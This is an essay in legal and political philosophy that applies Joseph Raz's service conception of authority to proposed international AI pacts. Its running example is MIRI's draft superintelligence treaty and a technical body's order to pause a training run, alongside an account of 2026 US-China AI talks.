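# Raz's Service Conception of Authority and the Legitimacy of AI Treaties

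## What would it mean for an AI pact to have authority over states?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the service conception of authority, the theory that authorities exist to serve those they govern. Roughly, a body has legitimate authority over someone when they would better follow the reasons they already have by obeying it than by relying on their own judgment. Raz worked the theory out mainly for governments and their citizens. Researchers and campaigners have proposed agreements between states, here called AI pacts, that would limit or supervise AI development to prevent a catastrophe. This section asks whether governments would have a duty to do what such a pact directs, or whether complying would merely be wise. Raz did not write about AI pacts, so any answer is an application of his theory.

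### An order to stop

Suppose a middle-sized country has joined an AI pact. A company there is carrying out a training run, the long computation that sets an AI model's internal parameters. Inspectors from the pact's technical body approved the run and are now monitoring it. They see behavior that worries them, and the body orders a pause. The government's own scientists have studied the same data and believe the run is safe.

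The power in this example comes from a real proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It is a sample treaty text with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. At least five things might lead the government to stop the run.

Other members might threaten the government with sanctions, or with sabotage of the data center, if the run goes on. The threat gives the government a reason to stop only to the extent that it expects the others to find out and act. This reason doesn't depend on whether the order was sound or whether anyone had the right to give it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of someone who hands over money at gunpoint. That person was obliged to do so, in the everyday sense, but had no obligation to.

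An incentive works the same way as a threat, except that it offers a benefit instead of a harm. In a 2026 conference paper with the same title as their MIRI text, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues suggest that benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure could persuade states to join. A government that turns down a benefit goes without it but wrongs nobody. The line between incentives and threats is blurry, since a state that has always bought its AI chips freely will take an offer of "access for members" as a threat to cut it off.

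Expert advice changes what the government has reason to believe about the benefits and drawbacks of a decision, but not the benefits and drawbacks themselves. If the inspectors have watched a hundred such runs and the national scientists only three, the inspectors' alarm is good evidence that the scientists missed something. Philosophers call this theoretical authority, meaning authority over belief. A government that rejects good advice may be foolish, but it has not disobeyed anyone.

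The government may also have promised, on joining, to carry out pause orders, and a promise creates a duty that survives a change of mind. But the government created this duty by its own act and owes it to the other members, who could waive it. The promise does not by itself show that the technical body has any right to give orders.

Finally, the order might be a directive that the government has a duty to obey. The order itself is then the reason to pause. If the body had looked at the same data and cleared the run, the government would have been free to continue. Philosophers call such reasons content-independent because, within some range, they hold whatever the order requires. An order to hand over territory would fall well outside that range, but within it the government has a duty to obey whether or not it agrees that the order is correct.

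A thought experiment helps to distinguish these. Suppose the government secretly lets the run finish, nobody ever finds out, and the model turns out to be harmless. If threats and incentives were its only reasons to stop, the government is better off for having continued. If it had only received advice, it took a risk despite a warning and got the result it wanted. If it had promised, it wronged the other members by breaking its word, although none of them suffered. If the body had authority, the government did wrong in a further way, by making a decision that belonged to the body.

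### Authority and legitimacy

Authority in this last sense is a right to impose duties on others by issuing directives. A directive can be a general rule, such as a cap on the size of training runs, or a single decision or order. The body issuing it must intend to bind its subjects, not just to inform them or offer them incentives.

A de facto authority is a body that claims a right to rule and that most of its subjects obey, whether or not it has that right. Most governments are at least de facto authorities. A protection racket that collects money through fear and claims no right to it is not even a de facto authority.

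"Legitimate" can mean two things. Social scientists who follow Max Weber often call an institution legitimate when the people under it believe that it has a right to rule, which surveys can measure. Philosophers usually mean that the institution really has the right. An institution can have the belief without the right, or the right without the belief. After a frightening accident, governments might put great faith in an inspectorate whose staff were incompetent, or they might distrust one that judged training runs far better than any ministry. Belief matters in practice, because a body that everyone ignores can do little good, but Raz's theory concerns the right. The right is also what matters to the government in the example, because its ministers want to know whether they must stop the run, which they could not learn by polling other ministers.

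### Why self-interest is not enough

Campaigners for an AI treaty tend to appeal to states' self-interest. Miotti (2026), who heads ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, developing a technology that could overpower every government's security forces and threaten human extinction. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its own proposal also says that nobody gains from building superhuman machines that then go rogue, but adds that AI capabilities bring real benefits and that states do not want to fall behind their rivals.

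This case is purely prudential because it appeals only to what each state stands to lose. It can be extremely strong, but it lasts only as long as the state's own calculation supports it, and the government in the example shows how easily that support can fail. Its ministers can accept all of Miotti's argument, and they do not want an AI that kills everyone either, but they do not believe that this run will produce one.

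A simple calculation shows what the prudential case depends on. Let *p* be the state's estimate of the probability that the system it is building would cause a catastrophe, *L* what it would lose in one, and *B* what it gains by going ahead. Let *q* be the probability that a rival builds an equally dangerous system if this state holds back, and assume that the two systems would be either both harmless or both catastrophic. Going ahead carries an expected loss of *pL*. Holding back still carries an expected loss of *qpL*, because the rival may build the system anyway. Self-interest therefore favors stopping only if

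*p*(1 − *q*)*L* > *B*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would do a thousand times as much harm as the run would do good. With *p* at 1% and *q* at 20%, the left side is 8*B*, and the state should stop. Without any change to the pact, the state should carry on if its scientists then lower *p* to 0.1%, which reduces the left side to 0.8*B*, or if *p* stays at 1% but *q* rises to 95%, which reduces it to 0.5*B*.

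*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) is mainly about the danger from a rising *q*. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Wagman proposes a remedy that doesn't depend on trust. Governments would agree in advance on warning signs and on which steps they will slow or pause when the signs appear. They would also make cheating so easy to detect, and penalize it so heavily, that complying is in their interest. This is a sensible design, and if it worked perfectly there might be little practical need for authority. But Wagman grants that perfect verification is impossible, and a government that thinks it can cheat unseen, or that cheating is worth the penalty, no longer has a prudential reason to comply.

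One reply is that a prudent state would consider the long term. If it defects whenever it expects to gain, other states will soon refuse to deal with it, so it does better to adopt a policy of keeping its agreements. This seems right, and it makes prudence much steadier than the bare formula suggests. But the state still decides when the policy no longer serves its interests. If the technical body has legitimate authority over the run, the body decides whether the run continues, and a government is not free to proceed just because it has recalculated *p* and got a lower number.

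Authority can also lapse if the body becomes unfit to give orders, for instance through corruption or loss of expertise. A single disagreement about one run does not normally make it unfit.

Governments also have moral reasons, independent of national advantage, not to gamble with the lives of people in other countries. But these reasons do not settle the example, because a government that is sure its run is safe will think it has already complied with them.

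### What treaty law adds

International lawyers say a state must comply with a treaty because it agreed to. A treaty is an agreement between states, normally in writing, that is governed by international law. Signing one usually does not bind a state. For most important treaties, the binding step is ratification, in which the state formally accepts the obligations, often after a vote in its legislature. The process can take years. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, which cut their nuclear arsenals, in 1991, but it entered into force only in 1994. Once a treaty is in force, the basic rule is *pacta sunt servanda*, or "agreements must be kept". Article 26 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties states this as a duty of the parties to perform the treaty in good faith.

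Governments also reach many understandings that they do not intend to be legally binding, in communiqués, fact sheets and conversations. These can matter a great deal in diplomacy, and a state that ignores one may lose credibility, but it does not breach a treaty.

The rule that treaties must be kept gives a state that has ratified a legal duty, but it leaves open whether the state also has a moral duty, and whether any such duty rests on its promise or on somebody's authority. How much this matters depends on the kind of treaty. Some are bare agreements, in which the parties fix the terms and then monitor each other. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for example, capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. START I and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles left implementation and verification to the parties, according to the commentary in the MIRI draft. A government that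 ratifies such a treaty knows more or less what it will have to do, so its promise explains most of its duty.

Other treaties rely on a standing organization. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectorate. Such an organization, or pact body, can inspect, interpret the treaty's terms, and in some designs set new limits or issue orders. No one knows at ratification what those orders will be. A government that receives one can fairly ask what gives these officials the right to decide, and the fact that it signed the treaty is at best part of the answer.

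### What the United States and China have agreed so far

As of early December 2026, the two leading AI powers have a forum for talks, a planned communication channel, and a spoken understanding about military AI. They have no agreement to limit AI development, let alone anything like a pact with its own institution.

The AI dialogue and the incident channel date from Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on September 23–25, 2026. The Chinese government's list of outcomes, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), records an agreement to set up a China-U.S. AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet covers the same two measures but uses Donald Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"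 dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Berkowitz added that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. By November 11, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

So there is a written record of a plan to talk. The published lists contain no limit on AI development and give nobody the power to tell either government to stop anything.

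The understanding about military AI is less clear. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Within that interview, the scope shifted from "any military decisions" to "major military actions". Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

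The Chinese account said that China and the United States would keep AI "always under human control", while Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). According to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), neither side has explained how the understanding would work in practice. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

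If Bessent's account is accurate, the two leaders may have exchanged a political promise. It would be hard to say what would break that promise, and the question of authority does not yet arise because no body exists that could claim authority.

### The MIRI draft as a running example

The MIRI draft helps show what authority over states would involve because it specifies institutions and numbers. Scher and colleagues offer it as an illustration, call the numbers guesses, and expect real negotiators to change both the institutions and the numbers. They also say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they list its drawbacks, including the loss of beneficial AI capabilities and of the US lead in AI.

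The central obligation is a ban on artificial superintelligence, which the text defines as AI so far beyond human cognitive ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Parties may not develop or deploy it, and they must prevent anyone under their jurisdiction from doing so. Because nobody knows where the point of no return lies, the ban also covers activities that materially advance toward superintelligence. The drafters would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do, but no one can confidently predict that before training, so the draft limits the computation that goes into them, measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations on a computer.

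| Limit in the draft | Level | What parties must do |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibit any training run above it |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ FLOP | Prohibit further training of an existing model above it |
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | Report runs above it in advance and obtain approval |
| Covered chip cluster | more than 16 H100-equivalents | Keep the chips in declared, monitored facilities |

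Sixteen H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about a week to reach the Monitored Threshold. The Strict Threshold is low, at about a third of the computation used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025.

Parties would have 120 days to find their larger chip clusters and move them into declared facilities, and would then update a register of them at least every 90 days. Before a training run above the Monitored Threshold, they would hand over the training code and give supervised access to the data. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. Other articles, which MIRI summarizes, cover the chip supply chain, restrictions on research, short-notice inspections, disputes, withdrawal on twelve months' notice, and action against non-party states.

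Two bodies would run all this. The Coalition Technical Body would do the monitoring, keep a list of permitted training techniques and propose changes to the rules. In urgent cases, its Director-General could immediately change the thresholds for up to thirty days. The Executive Council would oversee the technical body and decide by consensus. Its only members at the start would be the United States and China.

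The technical body issues the pause order in the opening example. If monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the body can order a pause in one run or a whole class of runs until it deems it safe to proceed. The clause does not require the government concerned to share the worry. The draft also treats unauthorized development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

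A government that received such an order would have four of the five kinds of reason to comply even if the technical body had no authority over it. It would face threats of sanctions and, in the extreme case, cyber or military attack. It would also have an incentive, since the draft reserves lawful access to large numbers of AI chips for parties. The monitoring results are expert evidence, and ratification was a promise. Because all four reasons would be present at once, an observer could infer very little from a government's compliance about whether the technical body had authority over it.

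The example uses a middle-sized country because each member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions, so on a plain reading the United States or China could cancel a pause order against its own laboratories. But inspectors from either country may withhold approval before a training run begins, and the veto does not cover their decisions because they do not represent the technical body. A Chinese inspector could therefore stop an American run from starting, and vice versa.

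*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier MIRI text from If Anyone Builds It, had the same computation limits but gave neither the United States nor China a veto of its own. Its fifteen-member council, which included the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, took most decisions by majority, so either country could have lost a vote over its own laboratories.

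## How does Raz's service conception work?

If the pact's technical body had authority, its pause order would give the government a duty it did not have before. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz discusses two problems that any such power raises, whether its holder is a parent, a traffic officer or a parliament.

The theoretical problem is how saying something can create a duty. Duties usually arise from facts about the world, for instance that a child is drowning. When a council lowers a speed limit, the road is no more dangerous than before, yet drivers supposedly have a new duty to slow down. The moral problem is how a rational agent could be right to obey. Rational agents work out what they have reason to do and then do it, whereas obedience seems to mean, in Raz's phrase, "subjecting one's will to that of another".

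### Wolff's challenge

Robert Paul Wolff's *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) argued that the moral problem is unsolvable for nearly every state. Wolff defines obedience as doing what people tell you to do because they tell you to do it. In Wolff's view, anyone who can choose and reason has a standing obligation to take responsibility for their actions, which includes making the final decision about what they ought to do. They may learn about their duties from others as one mathematician learns from another, by following the proof, but not as we learn about distant places from an explorer, by taking the explorer's word. Someone who meets this obligation never acts merely because someone else ordered it, so no ordinary state has a right to obedience. Wolff finds one exception, a direct democracy in which every citizen has voted for every law.

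This is a demanding standard. Wolff thought that Americans in 1970 were obliged to learn enough science to reach their own conclusions about nuclear policy.

Wolff's view does not recommend breaking the law. On a sinking ship where everyone else is obeying the captain, Wolff would probably do as the captain says too, because disobedience would cause harmful confusion. But Wolff would do the same, for the same reason, if the others had started following a passenger's "orders", and so denies that going along recognizes anyone's authority. A government could likewise comply with a pause order, stopping the run to avoid wrecking a useful arrangement, while denying that the technical body had any right to order it to stop.

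Wolff also concedes that it can be reasonable to give up some autonomy, as patients do when they put themselves in a doctor's hands. He even wonders whether, in a world of technical expertise, it is ever reasonable not to. Raz's theory offers an account of when it is reasonable. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur 2024) treats the service conception as a direct response to Wolff. The response is that we use our judgment to get things right, so someone who sees that they will get more things right by following a reliable guide is using their judgment well when they follow it.

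Raz set out the service conception as three theses in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). The dependence thesis is about how authorities should decide, the normal justification thesis about who has authority over whom, and the pre-emption thesis about how a directive affects the reasons its subjects already had. The 2006 article added the independence condition, which keeps authority out of matters that people should settle for themselves.

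### Which reasons should an authority act on?

According to the dependence thesis, authorities should base their directives on reasons that already apply to their subjects and that bear on what those subjects should do in the circumstances. Raz calls these dependent reasons. One of Raz's examples is an arbitrator whom two people ask to settle a dispute. The arbitrator should base the decision on the considerations that bear on the dispute, not on personal interest.

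Drug regulation is a similar case. Doctors, patients and manufacturers have reason to avoid medicines that do more harm than good, whether or not the law bans them. Regulators act on those reasons when they ban a medicine because trials showed that it damages the liver, but not when they ban it because a competitor paid them.

The thesis sets a standard for authorities rather than predicting their behavior, so the bribed regulators violate it without refuting it. It also lets authorities create new duties. Before there was a traffic law, people had reason to drive on the same side as everyone else but no duty to drive on the left, and a law can turn that reason into such a duty. Raz's wording has varied a little, and course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a version in which directives should rest "in the main" on dependent reasons, which leaves some room for other considerations, such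 as how much a rule would cost to administer.

A rule can respect the dependence thesis even if it matches no subject's reasons exactly. Drivers have reason to drive safely but no reason to stay below 50 kilometers an hour as such. The computation limits in the MIRI draft are similar because they are a proxy for danger. If the service conception applies to pact bodies at all, a body that enforced such a limit to prevent a catastrophe would be acting on dependent reasons.

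### Who has authority over whom?

An authority may try to act on its subjects' reasons but do it badly, so the normal justification thesis adds a test of success. A party normally has authority over a subject if the subject is likely to better follow the reasons that already apply to it by accepting the party's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

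Raz (1986) writes of "complying" with reasons, but Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, points out that "conforming" would be more accurate. In Raz's vocabulary, people comply with a reason when they act for that reason, and conform to it when they do what it requires, whatever their motive. In Hershovitz's example, Aaron has reason to visit his grandmother in the hospital but goes only because he hopes to run into Michelle, so he conforms to the reason without complying with it. Similarly, a patient who takes a pill because the doctor said so conforms to the medical reasons for taking it but acts on the doctor's word.

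Hershovitz uses doctors to show how the test works. Andy is ill and knows nothing about medicine, so he is more likely to take the right drug if he follows the orders of Eboo, a doctor. Eboo therefore has authority over Andy about which medicine to take. Dave is also ill, but he is a doctor himself, and his mother, who likes to dispense folk remedies, has no such authority over him. Eboo might have authority over Dave, even if Dave knows slightly more about the illness, because fear for his own health may impair Dave's judgment more than knowing slightly less impairs Eboo's.

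So the same person can have authority over one subject and not over another. Superior knowledge is only one way to pass the test, and Raz mentions several others in *The Morality of Freedom*. The authority may be less prone to bias or temptation, or the subjects may do worse at reaching a goal the more directly they aim at it. Deciding for themselves may also take more worry, time or money than it is worth. Finally, the authority may be able to achieve things that individuals could not achieve alone. Traffic law relies partly on this last advantage, since a government can get everyone to drive on the same side of the road even if it knows no more than they do about which side is better.

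Raz uses the thesis to answer the theoretical problem. Drivers already had reason not to endanger each other before the council announced its limit. If they will do this better by following the council's limits than by setting their own, they have reason to follow whatever limit the council sets within its field. The announcement then determines what that reason requires on this road. Similarly, if someone has promised to call a friend on every birthday, the date gives them a duty to call today, but only because of the promise.

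The word "normal" is a hedge, because Raz allowed that people might justify authority in other ways. He also never claimed to have proved the list of conditions complete.

### How a directive displaces other reasons

A subject who accepts that regulators judge drugs better than they do still has to decide how to treat an order. Raz thought it was a mistake to weigh the order alongside every other reason, and he explained why with the exclusionary reason, a concept from his earlier book *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). Moore, a critic of the concept, recalls in *Requiem for a Concept* that Raz later described the claim that such reasons are widespread as the book's only new thesis.

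A first-order reason is a reason to do something or not to do it. Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella, and a sore shoulder may be a reason not to. When first-order reasons conflict, we usually weigh them and do what they support on balance.

A second-order reason is a reason to act, or not to act, on some first-order reason. An exclusionary reason is a second-order reason not to act on a first-order one. In Hershovitz's example, the commissioner of Major League Baseball is a fan of the Milwaukee Brewers. For most people, being a fan is a good reason to support the team, but the job gives the commissioner a reason not to act on it when carrying out official duties.

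Excluding a reason is different from outweighing it. In Raz's example, Colin has promised his wife to decide about their son's schooling only on the basis of the boy's interests. Colin wants to give up his job and write a book, which he could not do if he had to pay school fees. This wish might be strong enough to change his decision if he counted it, but his promise excludes it regardless of its strength.

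A person may still think about an excluded reason, as long as it does not affect the decision. The commissioner may think about the Brewers all day, and Colin about his book. Exclusion also does not forbid the act that an excluded reason favors. The commissioner can make a ruling that helps the Brewers if the rules of baseball support it.

An order from a legitimate authority is both a first-order reason to do what the order requires and an exclusionary reason not to act on certain other reasons. Raz calls this combination a protected reason and uses it to distinguish orders from requests. A neighbor who asks for help with the groceries gives you a new reason to help, but expects you to weigh it against your other plans. A mother who orders her son to wash the dishes does not intend him to weigh the order against his wish to play tennis.

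Some critics reply that an order is just a heavier reason than a request. According to Hershovitz, Raz answers that some requests carry great weight and some orders exclude very little. A dying friend's request to look after a child may matter far more than a sergeant's order to polish boots. In *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, Heuer (2023) credits the account with explaining what is special about obligations without making them especially strong. The account also leaves obligations open to defeat, because a protected reason can still be outweighed by a reason it does not exclude.

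A directive excludes the reasons that the authority had the job of weighing, but not reasons that it could not take into account. Suppose regulators ban a cough medicine because it damages the liver, and a pharmacist thinks they are wrong. The ban excludes the pharmacist's opinion that the trial was too small and that the benefits outweigh the risk, because the regulators had the job of weighing those things. It presumably also excludes the profit on the remaining stock. But if a robber with a gun demands the medicine, the pharmacist's reason to stay alive still counts, and it easily defeats the ban.

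If the technical body had authority, its pause order would likewise exclude the national scientists' view that the run was safe. But suppose stopping the run at once would cut the power to a nearby hospital, and the body had no remit to consider local power supplies. The danger to the patients would then still be a reason to delay.

Writers on Raz differ slightly on which reasons an order excludes. Hershovitz thinks it excludes reasons both for and against the required act, as long as they fall within the authority's jurisdiction. Moreso's *On the Exclusionary Scope of Razian Reasons* limits the exclusion to reasons against what a legal norm prescribes. The difference rarely affects what anyone should do. On either view, a pharmacist who would have refused to sell the medicine anyway, out of concern for patients' livers, has not disobeyed. Moreso's more serious doubt is about how much legal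 norms exclude, both for citizens and for the judges who have to apply them. The boundary Raz draws around excluded reasons seems no sharper than the limits of the authority's jurisdiction, which are often vague.

According to the pre-emption thesis, a legitimate directive is a reason that subjects should not add to the other relevant reasons, because it "should exclude and take the place of some of them". Raz defends this partly by arguing that adding the directive to the reasons it already reflects would count those reasons twice. Suppose an arbitrator awards a disputed field to one neighbor on the strength of an old map and a witness. A party who then weighed the award, the map and the witness against the other side's case would be counting the same evidence twice. Similarly, after a court gives a binding judgment, the parties can no longer rely on their original claim, because the judgment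 has replaced it.

### Why second-guessing destroys the benefit

There is also an argument from accuracy. Raz made it in general terms in *The Morality of Freedom*, but some invented numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose a subject and an authority each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about what the subject should do. The subject judges 70 of them rightly and the authority 85. Their answers might overlap like this:

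| Who judges rightly | Number of decisions |
|---|---|
| Both | 60 |
| Only the authority | 25 |
| Only the subject | 10 |
| Neither | 5 |

A subject who always obeys the authority acts rightly 85 times. If the subject instead overrides the authority in the 35 cases where they disagree, the subject gains 10 right decisions and loses 25. That leaves 70, the same as if the authority did not exist. The result would be the same however often the two agreed, because someone who obeys only the orders they agree with always does what they would have done anyway.

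Giving the authority some extra weight, but not the last word, only partly helps. Suppose the subject defers in most disagreements but overrides the authority when it feels very sure, which happens in 14 of the 35. If feeling sure doesn't make it more likely to be right, the subject will be right in about 4 of the 14 and the authority in about 10. With these overrides, the subject gets 79 right instead of the 85 it would get by always deferring.

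The exception is a class of cases that the subject can identify in advance and judges better than the authority does. Suppose 20 of the 100 decisions are about a river that the subject has fished for decades. The subject gets 18 of these right and the authority gets 14. On the other 80, the authority gets 71 right and the subject gets 52. If the subject follows its own judgment about the river and obeys the authority on everything else, it gets 89 right, more than either would alone. The normal justification thesis then gives the authority a right to be obeyed on the other 80 decisions, but not on those about the river.

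The subject needs to be able to recognize these cases by something other than its disagreement with the order. "Questions about the river" meets this condition, but "questions that the authority got wrong" does not, because the subject could only identify those using its own judgment, which is right less often than the authority's. A strong feeling of certainty might also work if the record showed that the subject was usually right when it felt certain, but many people who feel certain have never checked.

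The numbers don't reflect that some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose that one of the authority's 15 mistakes does as much harm as 20 ordinary ones. Its mistakes then do 34 units of harm, against 30 for the subject's, so the subject does better alone even though it is wrong twice as often. A comparison of how well people conform to their reasons therefore has to weigh each reason by how much it matters. In a training run, an unnecessary pause might waste some weeks, while a mistaken all-clear might be catastrophic, so a simple count of right decisions would be little help in deciding whether to trust the inspectors.

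### Matters to decide for oneself

An authority may decide much better than its subjects would and still lack the right to decide for them. A wise aunt might choose a better spouse for her nephew than he would. Most of us still think he should choose, and might think so even if we were certain he would choose worse.

The independence condition deals with such cases by requiring that acting rightly on the matter be more important than deciding for oneself. *The Morality of Freedom* already included the idea that a case for authority had to outweigh the value of running one's own life. The 2006 article made this idea a condition alongside the normal justification thesis, and also required that subjects be able to find out that the authority is legitimate.

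Drug safety easily meets the condition, because few people would accept a higher risk of poisoning in order to work out for themselves which medicines are poisonous. Traffic meets it just as clearly. Marriage and friendship do not, and perhaps neither does the choice of a career. Many cases in between are disputed, and Raz gives no formula for deciding them. Whether states have a comparable interest in deciding for themselves depends on what their sovereignty is for.

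The condition also shows where Raz disagrees with Wolff. Wolff thinks people are obliged to decide for themselves in everything they do, so even a patient who reasonably defers to the doctor loses autonomy. Raz thinks deciding for oneself is very valuable in some matters and only slightly valuable in others, which seems closer to how most people live. But his answer to the moral problem therefore depends on judgments about what is worth deciding for oneself. Someone who agreed with Wolff on those judgments could accept every step of the argument from accuracy and still refuse to obey.

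Raz's account also changes how we can read the sinking ship example. Raz can agree with Wolff that what matters is avoiding confusion, and that a passenger whom everyone followed would be as good as the captain. Wolff concludes that authority plays no part here. On Raz's account, the fact that following one person avoids confusion may be precisely what gives that person, whether captain or passenger, authority in the emergency. In practice, Wolff's passengers decide with each order whether going along would do more good than harm, while passengers who accept the captain's authority do not reopen the question of which lifeboat to launch first.

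### What subjects can be wrong about

For Raz, reasons are facts that count in favor of doing something, so people can be mistaken about which reasons they have. Otherwise, it would mean little to talk of conforming better to reasons. On Chang's (2013) reading, Raz sees normativity as a relation of appropriateness between features of the world and our responses to them.

In *El problema de la autoridad*, the Spanish version of the 2006 article, Raz gives the example of someone who says "my reason for leaving was that I was afraid of missing the last bus". The speaker is reporting what they took to be a reason. If the buses ran all night, the speaker had no such reason, although the fear explains why they left.

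So subjects can be mistaken about their reasons, and therefore about who has authority over them. If Dave came to believe that his mother's remedies worked better than modern medicine, she would still have no authority over his treatment. If Andy distrusted all doctors, Eboo would still pass the normal justification test, provided Andy could have found out that Eboo was reliable. A government's sincere belief that its training run was safe would likewise explain why it wanted to carry on, but whether it had reason to stop would depend on how dangerous the run was, given the evidence that people could obtain.

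Power does not determine legitimacy either. Raz suggests that the legitimate government of Poland in 1940 was arguably the one in exile in London, although it had no power over the population at home. He adds that its legitimacy depended on its recognition by most Poles and some foreign countries. So legitimacy can depend partly on what people believe, for instance because a body that nobody recognizes cannot get people to act together. But recognition would not be enough to make a government legitimate if it served its subjects' reasons badly.

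A subject can conform better to its reasons and still end up worse off, because the normal justification thesis counts all of the subject's reasons, whether they concern its own interests or those of others. A manufacturer that obeys a ban on a harmful drug may lose a lot of money, but it still follows its reasons better, because it already had a strong reason not to injure its customers.

Raz did not sharply divide these reasons into prudential and moral ones. He thought our well-being consists largely in success at worthwhile pursuits, and many of these, like teaching or raising children, are largely about other people. A teacher who stays late to help a struggling pupil would find it hard to say how much of the reason was self-interest and how much was morality. Authority does not depend on this division, since an order can bind even if every reason behind it is prudential, as with Eboo's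 instructions to Andy.

### Less authority than governments claim

Governments usually claim authority over everyone in their territory, on every matter they choose to regulate. The service conception is unlikely to support a claim that broad, because its test compares how well a given person would do on a given matter with and without the authority's guidance, and the result will vary by person and by matter.

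In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz gives the examples of an expert pharmacologist, over whom the government may have no authority on drug safety, and a villager who has lived beside a river all their life and may know better than officials how to look after it. The pharmacologist may know enough about drugs to do better without the regulations, but is probably no better than anyone else at deciding how fast cars should go through town, so the government still has authority over them on the road.

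The pharmacologist may still have reasons to obey drug law. Raz points out that people can have good reasons, including moral ones, to obey the laws of a government that has no legitimate authority, and writers often cite the value of stability. The same can be true where a legitimate government has gone beyond its authority. An expert who sells unlicensed drugs may encourage people who know much less to do the same, and may make the rules harder to enforce. But these reasons lack the exclusionary force of a legitimate directive, so other reasons will sometimes outweigh them.

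Raz accepts that this conflicts with what many people believe. Most political authorities, and possibly all, claim more authority than they have under his theory, and the public tends to believe them. A philosopher who thinks nearly everyone is wrong about something should explain why they are wrong. Raz thinks he has less to explain than someone who denies that there can be any legitimate authority, because on his view people are right that governments have authority and wrong only about how far it extends.

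## What reasons do states have that a pact could serve?

Raz's pharmacologist and villager are people, and it is fairly clear what it means for a person to have a reason. But the pause order goes to a government. To apply the normal justification thesis to the order, we have to ask whether the state would follow its existing reasons better by obeying. It is less clear what it means for a state to have reasons, since it has no health or children to protect.

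Continuing the disputed training run might bring the country's citizens new medicines and higher incomes, make the country less dependent on foreign technology, and help the ministers win the next election. It might also kill people at home and abroad. Some of these considerations may not be reasons for the state, and a pact body would gain no authority by serving those that aren't.

### Three views of the state

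A reason is self-regarding if it rests on an act's effects on the agent, and other-regarding if it rests on the act's effects on others. In *You Can't Tell Me What to Do!*, the political philosopher Antoinette Scherz gives the example of buying a cake both to eat some and to share it with a friend. It is less obvious who counts as "others" when the agent is a state. Scherz considers three views of what a state is, and the answer is different on each.

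On one view, the state is an institution that exists to serve its citizens. Its parliament, ministries and courts have no interests that count for their own sake, so its reasons come from the reasons of the people it governs, just as a hospital should buy a scanner because its patients need one. But the state is still distinct from its citizens, so we can ask whether it serves them well. When it protects them from a dangerous AI, it therefore acts for an other-regarding reason, one that concerns the interests of others.

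On another view, the state is simply the sum of its citizens, and its reasons are theirs. Many of these reasons concern how citizens treat each other. Others concern foreigners, because people have duties to respect everyone and still have them after forming a state with only some people. Having a state may change how they fulfil these duties.

The third view treats the citizens as a people that acts collectively. This adds reasons that no citizen has alone, such as the people's interest in its economy or in governing itself. Scherz counts these reasons as self-regarding. Fellow citizens are now parts of this collective agent, so protecting them no longer looks like something done for others, though protecting other peoples still does.

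Scherz thinks the third view is too simple on its own. Peoples are internally divided, and some, including many indigenous peoples, do not match the borders of any state. A people's autonomy also depends on the autonomy of its members, so the state cannot ignore what it owes them individually. Scherz concludes that states have a domain in which they may decide for themselves, but a much smaller one than individuals have.

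The three views differ most on the benefits of the training run. On the collective view, higher national income is the people's own affair, while on the institutional view the government pursues it on behalf of others. The danger to foreigners is an other-regarding reason on all three views.

### States or individuals as the final subjects

The legal philosopher John Tasioulas extended the service conception to states by putting the state in the place of Raz's individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law* explains that international law's authority can then vary by area, so the law on the use of force might bind a state that trade law does not. Its authority can also vary by state, which raises the question of whether the leading AI powers are bound less than others.

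In a passage Scherz quotes, Tasioulas says that states have reasons "to respect and promote the collective self-determination" of other peoples. He doubts that states could act on these reasons without rules that bind all of them. So even on the direct extension, a state's reasons go beyond its national interest.

However, a state lacks the moral status of a human being, so it is not obvious why its freedom to decide should matter. According to the encyclopedia, sovereignty protects people's collective identity and self-determination, which matter to them. It also says that international law, by recognizing a right to self-determination, accepts that people prefer their own bad rulers to foreign ones, even if the foreign rulers might be more competent. This preference is a serious obstacle for a theory that bases authority on better guidance.

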